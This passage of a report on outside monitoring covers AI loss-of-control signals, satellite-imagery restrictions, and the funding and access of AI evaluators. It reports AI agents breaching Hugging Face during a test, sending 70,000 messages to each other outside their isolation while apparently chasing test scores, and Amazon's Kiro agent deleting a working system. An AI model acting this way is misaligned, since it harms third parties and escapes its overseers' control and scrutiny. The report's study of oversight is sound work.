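An agent may also misbehave without any user noticing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) lists 12 observable traces that such an agent could leave. Bollinger and colleagues worked with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and nuclear monitoring. The paper covers both agents that escape their computer system and acquire resources, and agents that an institution has legitimately installed but that gradually go beyond what their operators intended.

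Bollinger and colleagues rate each trace by how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Only two rate high on both: transcripts that users post, and output that goes far beyond what a task requires or seems much too sophisticated for it. Procurement records, public code and incident databases are easy to examine but reveal less. Signs that an agent has copied itself to other computers would reveal a lot but are hard to find without a regulator's powers.

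The experts had most confidence in monitoring the network traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues write that this needs no privileged access, but they also say that cloud companies and model providers are the ones who can see such traffic. The second statement is more convincing, because an outsider can look up who owns an internet address but normally can't watch traffic between two companies' computers.

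The paper concludes that, overall, open-source intelligence is "complementary, not primary". It can reveal anomalies and help justify demands for access, but it can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in a company's internal logs. The paper isn't an independent check on the study of X, because Shaffer Shane advised its authors and they recommend his team's method. But that connection makes their admission that outsiders also need company logs more credible, since they had good reason to emphasize what open sources can do.

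In June, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control, so they could not test their list against one. A serious incident followed within three weeks.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report on the incident with press accounts.

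| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI's most advanced agents show signs of uncontrolled behaviour | Some OpenAI employees |
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| July 22 | OpenAI describes an "unprecedented cyber incident" | The public |
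| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | The public |

The victim announced the breach four days before the developer worked out that its own agents had probably caused it. *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian magazine Профиль, cites a Reuters report that the attack lasted several days and was noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI informed.

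None of the trackers could have found this incident by their usual methods. The agents were working in a test, so there was no ordinary user to post a screenshot. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the explanation was in OpenAI's records. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board of their own, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Outsiders learned this only because OpenAI let METR examine what the agents had written.

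The employees' early observations became public last. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, dates this disclosure to the same week as the published investigations. If the report is accurate, people at OpenAI had a warning before the attack, much as officials in Wuhan knew about the first pneumonia cases before anyone posted about them online. An outside monitor with the same information could at least have asked why the test continued.

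Publicity also led to further discoveries. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, in tests dating back to April. Evidence of these breaches had existed for up to three months before Anthropic told the public. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had conducted a hacking campaign against real people during one of its security tests.

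In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its warning scale, which starts at zero. In IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 1 is for signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same danger. The summer's incidents fall between these descriptions because they began in tests but damaged real systems. The assessment helps officials compare the incidents, but it relies on what Hugging Face, the developers and the British institute chose to report.

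### What journalists learned from insiders

Reporters sometimes obtain information from inside a company without its consent. In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times revealed Kiro's role in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter.

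Outsiders still disagree about what the case shows. Bollinger and colleagues use it as a leading example of an agent that decided on its own to delete and rebuild a working system. Amazon blamed a person who had given the tool too much access, and said the failure affected one service in one region. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can act recklessly only if someone has given it the power to do so. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who also include the case, note that the full details are not public. The journalists established that the event happened, but could not provide the logs that would show how Kiro reached its decision.

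OpenAI kept an earlier security failure private for longer. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and stole details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was acting alone. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff learned of it. Hundreds of people already knew, so a lack of evidence does little to explain the delay.

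In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit documents to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the article appeared and released former employees from the promise.

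## Who controls the data that outside monitors need

Outside monitors rarely own the data they use, so a company or government that controls the data can stop an investigation by delaying or refusing access, without disputing the findings. This happened to many monitors at once in 2026, when Planet, the company whose images revealed the Yumen silos, stopped releasing new images of most of the Middle East.

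### Planet's images of the Iran war

*Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how much newsrooms learned from satellite images in the first week of the war. On March 2, CNN showed a smoking operations center in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. The next day, The New York Times published a first list of damage to American bases in the Gulf.

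Images also helped to document the strike on the elementary school in Minab, where Iran says 175 people died. In CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), journalists compared Planet's pictures from before and after the strike and saw destroyed buildings that appeared to belong to a neighbouring military compound, and a hole in the roof of another building. The pictures did not show whose missile had hit the site. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States was responsible. By April 6, numerous news organizations had reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that the investigation was still open.

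On March 6, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. On March 9, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. The company had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said that no government had required the change and that it was "Planet's decision," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

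On April 4 Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, and backdated the rule to March 9. This time it told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to do this "voluntarily". The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended. Until then, it would release individual images for urgent needs or "in the public interest", which Planet itself would judge. If the 14-day rule had worked as announced, customers could already see images taken up to March 21, so the backdating apparently removed access to about twelve days of images.

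Planet would not say exactly which area it had restricted, but BBC journalists worked it out from their own access to the company's portal. The area seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to Antena 3's *Orientul Mijlociu, „în beznă” după ce o firmă americană a restricționat imaginile*.

### Whether the images came back

*Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), in the trade publication SatNews, reported on July 5, almost four months after the cutoff date, that Planet had restored its Middle East images. Service cannot have fully returned to normal, because four days later MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026) relayed a New York Times investigation that described the restrictions as still in force. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on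 November 30 that they also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help to assess harm to civilians.

Some recent pictures did reach the press. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which relays a New York Times opinion video about the restrictions, opens with a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on September 18. Planet may have reopened part of its archive in July while still controlling new images, or it may have lifted the restrictions and later reimposed them. The September picture fits either explanation, as well as the case-by-case releases Planet promised in April. A researcher planning a long study of the region therefore could not know which images would be available the next month.

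### Vantor's own rules

Vantor, formerly Maxar, is the other large American supplier. During conflicts it may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces operate or an adversary is attacking. It applied these limits to parts of the Middle East in March. Vantor said it decides on such controls itself, and told Reuters that the government had not contacted it.

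That seems to conflict with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every provider. The request may not have reached Vantor, or officials may have seen no need to ask because Vantor already restricted the places they cared about.

Vantor promised to give journalists images of Iran and other parts of the region without delay, though it has never given newsrooms pictures of American or allied forces. In the first days of the war it mostly released images of damage to Iranian sites, according to CJR, and its occasional releases from the Gulf soon stopped. Even accurate pictures can mislead if they come mainly from one side of a war, and a reader who relied on Vantor's releases would have learned much more about the damage done by American missiles than by Iranian ones.

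### The case for withholding images

Fresh images can help an enemy kill people by showing where aircraft are parked, where a radar stands and whether the last attack destroyed it. Planet photographs most of the world's land every day, so its pictures could be especially useful for tracking things that move. In a statement in AsiaOne, the company said it wanted to avoid contributing "in any way" to attacks on allied personnel and civilians. The danger from Iranian attacks was real, as six Americans had just died in Kuwait.

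It is unclear whether withholding American satellite images hindered Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iran used pictures from any American supplier, and Iran had other sources. It bought a Chinese satellite in 2024, and leaked Iranian documents show that commanders used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports that in May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned the Chinese company that operated the satellite, and three other entities, for supplying images that enabled Iranian strikes. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily photograph the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

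Iran's other sources of imagery weaken the case for restriction but do not eliminate it. One satellite passes over a base much less often than Planet's fleet of more than 200, and Chinese suppliers could refuse a request or charge more for it. A short delay would remove most of the danger, since an aircraft photographed two weeks ago has probably moved. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center in California, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" but that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He guessed that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, thought the policy would affect what Americans could learn more than it would affect the battlefield. Gohd (2026), in *It probably will start a precedent*, quotes her fear that governments will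 repeat the policy.

The evidence for Lair's guess is circumstantial. The images had embarrassed the Pentagon, and the restricted area included places where the United States had no officially stationed forces. But officials worried about troops' safety might also have drawn the boundary too widely, and neither the Pentagon nor the White House has explained the request.

### Orders, requests and contracts

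Since 1992, American satellite companies have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a government science agency. The licence allows the government to order a company, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, to stop collecting or distributing images, a power called shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the press from censorship in advance.

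The government has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could take sharp pictures of the country, and the Pentagon bought all of its available capacity there. That would be much harder today because many more satellites are in orbit, many of them foreign.

In 1996 Congress also restricted images of Israel directly. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment barred American companies from selling images of the country sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. In practice this kept the resolution limit at two metres until 2020, when NOAA changed it to 40 centimetres because foreign images had improved.

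A formal order has disadvantages for the government. Rules adopted in 2020 require restrictions to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, and they acknowledge that foreign satellites can supply much of the same material. An indefinite blackout of most of the Middle East would be hard to defend under that standard. An informal request does not have to meet it, and a company that agrees to one has no order to appeal.

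Companies have strong reasons to agree to government requests. Some operators earn up to 59 percent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, according to MigNews. A company at that level would risk more than half its income by refusing a request, and its newsroom customers bring in far less. Bill Greer, who used to work at Maxar, told the BBC that when the biggest customer is also the regulator, there is little difference between voluntary and involuntary compliance. Greer has cofounded a nonprofit satellite venture that would compete with these companies, but the size of their government contracts supports his point.

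Congress may make the government's control more explicit. By late 2026 the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite industry, especially companies with government contracts. New rules could give officials tighter control over what companies sell abroad. They could also help outside monitors if they required the government to put its requests in writing and give each one an end date.

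### Ukraine in March 2025

The government can also cut off access to images it has already bought. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite images for the US government, runs an online service that lets allies use commercial images under American contracts. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to it, as part of a wider pause in aid and intelligence after a public quarrel between Trump and President Zelensky. Much of the material came from Maxar, which said each customer decides how to share the data it has bought. Access resumed after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

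These were unclassified pictures from a private company, and Ukraine lost access to them because of a political dispute unrelated to their contents. In May 2024, Ukraine had itself announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because Russia could use them for targeting.

CJR reports that after the suspension, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from other governments in "sovereign" systems, which a country controls itself. These systems protect governments that can afford a satellite, but a university team still has to ask someone else for images.

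### What foreign and public satellites can replace

After April 2026, newsrooms bought images from European, Asian and South American suppliers. Airbus, the European aerospace company, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution image. But an investigator has to know where to look before buying one, whereas Planet's daily coverage let investigators discover unreported events.

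Free images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, filled part of the gap. Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal, and Bellingcat used Copernicus radar data to map damage in Iran and the Gulf. For large objects, Copernicus images can work about as well as commercial ones. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that researchers at Oregon State University used Copernicus radar satellites to estimate earthquake damage in Venezuela.

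The loss is severe for small objects. Suppose a school building measures 30 by 15 metres, or 450 square metres, and a missile has left a hole two metres wide in its roof.

| Resolution | Typical source | Pixels covering the building | Pixels covering the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Copernicus (Sentinel-2) | 4.5 | less than 1 |
| 3 metres | Planet's daily images | 50 | less than 1 |
| 50 centimetres | Commercial high-resolution image | 1,800 | 16 |

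An analyst could tell from the coarsest image that something had changed at the site, but not that a missile had struck a particular roof. Abdel-Ghani describes a similar problem in Gaza, where a tool built in 2023 combined European images with sharper American ones. Without the American images, researchers have more trouble identifying the kind of building destroyed and the weapon used.

The Washington Post found the most inventive substitute, which was Iran's own published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by American forces and their partners. Reporters compared them with older Planet pictures and Copernicus images, and concluded that they were genuine. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. In the older Planet images, they also found ten damaged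 structures that Iran's pictures had not shown. The work depended on what one side in the war chose to publish, and the reporters could check those images only because they still had Planet's earlier ones.

Substitutes also take time. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with several newsrooms, told CJR that verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. A count of damaged structures made several weeks later still helps historians and Congress, but it comes too late to correct the first official account.

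Governments also control the data from public satellites. The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in Landsat, the American programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972, and has told NASA to study whether companies could take over the work. Greer's venture, Common Space, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups, but it will need money to build the satellite and a licence from a country outside American control.

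### Social media and Chinese databases

Researchers who study social media have lost access in similar ways, though usually for commercial reasons. CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, let journalists see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on August 14, 2024, a few months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds some data, such as comments and view counts, but only researchers at universities and nonprofit institutions can apply, which excludes most newsrooms.

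Twitter used to give approved academics up to ten million posts a month for free. In 2023, under Elon Musk, who later renamed the company X, it ended this arrangement and began to charge. That year's plan for smaller businesses cost $5,000 a month for one million posts. At that price, the posts behind the CLTR study of scheming would have cost about $20,000. Since November 2024, X's terms have also required anyone who collects posts without permission to pay $15,000 for every million collected in a day. In 2023 the company sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had criticized it, over how the group had obtained data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X had sued to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay for its defence, and a smaller group might have stopped publishing.

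China has restricted sources that specialists had used for years. In the spring of 2023, CNKI, the country's largest academic database, suspended foreign access to some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Foreign users of Wind, a financial data service, lost access to some company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that the restrictions came after American think tanks published studies of China's military and technology that used such sources.

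If that explanation is right, the think tanks' success helped close their own sources, as Lair suspects happened with the images of Iran. Researchers can hide where they got a document, but then readers cannot check it. They can also ask a colleague in China to download documents for them, but the colleague would be taking a serious risk, because China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security.

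The European Union has gone furthest in making access a legal right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those outside universities, may request information that is already public on the platform if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal information, such as how a platform recommends posts.

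Regulators have begun to enforce these rules. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such access too burdensome.

The right covers only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. A study of Russian propaganda in Germany could qualify, but one that used soldiers' posts to track a military build-up in Asia probably could not. A chatbot falls under Article 40 only if the Commission classifies it as a large platform or search engine.

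### Testing AI models without permission

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but the developer can close a user's account over the questions they ask. Many safety tests involve behaviour that terms of service prohibit. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures, but a tester has to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. The developer may be unable to distinguish the tester from the hackers in its misuse reports.

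The artist Reid Southen ran into this problem in late 2023, when he showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. Losing one account is a small punishment, but a researcher who needs a thousand tests for a paper may lose months of work.

As a remedy, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension.

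Criminals would also claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet applicants beforehand, or that developers offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Independent vetting would also prevent a company from reserving access for researchers it likes. The legal promise carries little danger, because it would not protect a thief who ignored the disclosure rules. The technical promise is riskier, because a vetted account could be stolen or misused.

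American law gives testers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and tests for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass safeguards on AI models, partly because it thought their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their services rather than from copyright law.

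The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the safe-harbor proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models and not to retaliate against good-faith testing or publication. Their disclosure rules should not normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers also decide which evaluators meet the criteria for suitability, so they still control access.

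These protections matter little for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take back a copy. For other models, a safe harbor protects testers who learn about a model by asking it questions. It does not give them access to the company's logs or to models that the public cannot use.

### Evaluators whom the companies admit

In 2026 developers released several of their strongest models to selected users first. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organizations, and Axios reported that the company would reserve the model's full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of that month. Developers have a good reason to keep models that can break into computers away from attackers. But as with Planet's images, the restrictions also exclude people who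 want to check the company's claims.

Evaluators such as METR can test models before release and see more than the public does, but they need the developer's consent. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not been subject to this requirement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the conclusions, but a developer with the right to approve a report could also block it, and the public might never learn that the evaluation took place.

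On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn things that tests of a finished model would not reveal. At OpenAI that summer, for instance, they might have heard about the agents' uncontrolled behaviour in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

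How useful outside evaluators are to everyone else depends on the terms under which they work. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has good reason to avoid displeasing it. An evaluator who may speak only to management could make the company safer without making the public any better informed. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, much as Planet replaced a two-week delay with an indefinite one.

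Companies can withdraw from voluntary outside scrutiny more easily than from scrutiny required by law. Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors would still need access to internal logs and unreleased models to find what outsiders cannot. Newsrooms and researchers would need to see the results, or at least a summary detailed enough to compare with the company's own account.

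## Funding, incentives and legitimacy of outside monitors

Monitors with good access still have to pay for salaries, satellite images and lawyers. Three questions are easily confused: who pays, whether the payer's interests change the findings, and what gives an unelected body the right to watch anyone. A monitor funded by a partisan donor may still publish accurate findings, and having no financial conflicts does not give a monitor the right to collect whatever data it likes.

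### The Yale lab and its government grant

The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale's School of Public Health uses satellite images and open sources to trace Ukrainian children whom Russia has taken from occupied areas. Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025) reports that the lab began this work in 2022 with $6 million in federal money. The lab was part of the Conflict Observatory, a State Department programme that documented possible war crimes. By March 2025 it had tracked more than 8,400 children to at least 57 facilities.

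The State Department halted funding for a research lab tracking abducted Ukrainian children in late February 2025. Its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said officials had reviewed many grants to see whether each "worked within our framework of what was in America's interest", according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department cuts funding for program tracking abducted Ukrainian children*. She cited policy, not the quality of the research. More than 15 members of Congress feared that someone had permanently deleted the lab's database, according to NPR's *Trump admin. cuts funding for program that tracked Ukrainian children* (2025). Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) that the cut might have compromised evidence of war crimes.

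The department then restored the money for six weeks so the lab could transfer its data to other authorities. In June the lab was preparing to close, although 30 members of Congress, two of them Republicans, had asked the department to keep funding it. Private donations have since kept the work going, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*. Other groups with the same sponsor also lost money. The lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, told Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, that his "entire sector" faced "an extinction event".

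The State Department influenced which subject the lab could afford to study and for how long, but nothing suggests that it altered the lab's findings. Private donors have a similar influence. One of them is a Ukrainian American women's organization, which has more reason to pay for research on Ukraine's children than on another war.

### Philanthropists and customers

Bellingcat, a foundation based in the Netherlands, is funded by grants, donations and fees for training workshops. It refuses money directly from national governments, but it has accepted grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that the US Congress finances. Russian officials cite such grants when they dismiss its work. Although the grants make it fair to ask why Bellingcat investigates Russia so often, they are a poor reason to reject its account of flight MH17. Readers can compare the published photographs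 themselves, and a Dutch-led criminal investigation reached the same conclusion.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation to the institute of $70,000 or more. Donations with a stated amount totaled about $50.1 million by October 2026, and $47.8 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. This money has let Epoch publish expensive research for free, including the data center database, for which Coefficient gave $2.74 million in March 2026. But Epoch would lose nearly all its donations if Coefficient changed its priorities.

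This money is partly tied to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's budget, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000, both invested early in Anthropic. Epoch also holds some AI and semiconductor stocks, which it says would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings are sensible financial planning, but they give an institute that measures AI progress a stake in how investors see that progress.

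Monitors can also sell their work, but customers then influence which subjects get attention. Security companies, for example, publish little about attacks on activists. Epoch has studied trends in AI training for the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Investors want accurate forecasts, which is a healthy incentive, but investors profit most from forecasts that nobody else has seen. Epoch says it prioritizes projects with public results, though it makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

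### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented conflict over company money in AI monitoring concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which Epoch kept secret so that AI companies could not train their models on the answers.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems. Some had presumably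 assumed that no AI company would see their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the institute's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing as a separate test. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

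Epoch's explanations did not quite match. Replying to the forum post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who paid. In the later statement, Epoch said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told every mathematician that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some.

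Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Some readers thought the promise did not address the main danger, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise the score, without training on the answers. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath. One commenter replied that companies already have plenty of hard problems to practise on, so the advantage may have been small.

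The 50 withheld solutions offered limited protection. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, its score on 50 problems will usually fall between 13 and 37 percent. If a model scored 25 percent on the 250 problems OpenAI could see in full and 15 percent on the other 50, the gap would look suspicious but could still be due to chance.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated or that its funding made Epoch more lenient. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10 percent, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. Epoch could have withheld this result if it had wanted to please its sponsor. It suggested innocent explanations for the gap, including that OpenAI had let the model use more computation and had used a different selection of problems.

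The terms of the contract did more damage than the payment. One forum reader estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, less than the $4.1 million general grant Epoch had received from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. In return for its funding, OpenAI obtained ownership, privileged access and a period of secrecy. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset. It still works for AI companies, including OpenAI, which in 2026 commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data.

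### What METR and Apollo Research accept

METR and Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deception, both evaluate AI companies' models, but they have opposite rules about payment. The table draws on METR's account of its funding and Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies | Refuses them | Generally asks for a fair market price, never dependent on the result |
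| Other money from AI companies | Refuses it, as well as donations from employees of frontier developers | Refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Free use of models | Accepts it, in significant amounts | Not covered by the published rules |
| Conflicts of interest | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation |

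Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid for their work, as in larger and more established industries. Fees also discourage companies from requesting evaluations they do not value. But the next contract might depend on the result of an evaluation even if no single payment does. Apollo also has philanthropic income, including a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*), which should make losing one client less damaging. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

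METR's rule means it need not worry about losing a fee, though it still worries about losing access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on earlier agreements.

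METR describes its concessions to the companies in a footnote. Any company could leave the project silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove such information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

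Some of these choices are ordinary editorial caution, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement, even though it took no money from any of them. A reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Subpoenas and the Stanford Internet Observatory

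Organizations that watch powerful companies or politicians also face legal costs, which can exhaust a small budget even if they never lose a case. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, NBC News reported. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit in which Elon Musk tried to stop the company from changing its corporate structure.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that had supported California's law on frontier AI. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages about the law. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

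Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk, who owned a competing AI company, was funding or coordinating its critics. That was reasonable to ask, since readers of a monitor's findings also need to know who pays for them, and at least one subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had received money from Musk years earlier. But OpenAI could have answered the question by requesting a list of donors. Messages about a state law had much less to do with Musk's lawsuit, and a former employee may not contact a watchdog again if the company can obtain the conversation. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticized the subpoenas.

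The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, faced pressure from politicians. Before the 2020 American election, it joined other researchers in alerting social media companies to thousands of links with misleading claims about voting. The companies labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about a third of them. Republicans in Congress, led by Jim Jordan, accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives and demanded documents. Activists also sued.

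The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left in 2023, and in June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the group down. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It said some work, including research on child safety, would continue, but the founding grants would soon run out. Outside pressure and expiring grants are compatible explanations, because donors and universities are less likely to renew a project that brings subpoenas and large legal bills.

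### By what right outsiders monitor

Anyone can study a satellite image and publish an opinion about it without official permission. Outside monitors cannot search a building or fine a company, so in most cases they need no more authority than a newspaper does. The objection that they lack authority is stronger when someone with power acts directly on their findings. The Stanford researchers could not delete posts themselves, but social media companies could do so based on their findings, and the people who wrote the posts usually had no chance to reply to the researchers first.

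Probably the most common complaint about outsiders is that they are not held accountable for errors. Zegart objects that they do not lose their jobs for mistakes, but secret agencies are often no more accountable. In 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, rejected a recommendation from the agency's inspector general to consider disciplining officials for failures before September 11. Outsiders can at least be sued. The two innocent men shown on the New York Post's front page after the Boston bombing sued for defamation, and the newspaper settled.

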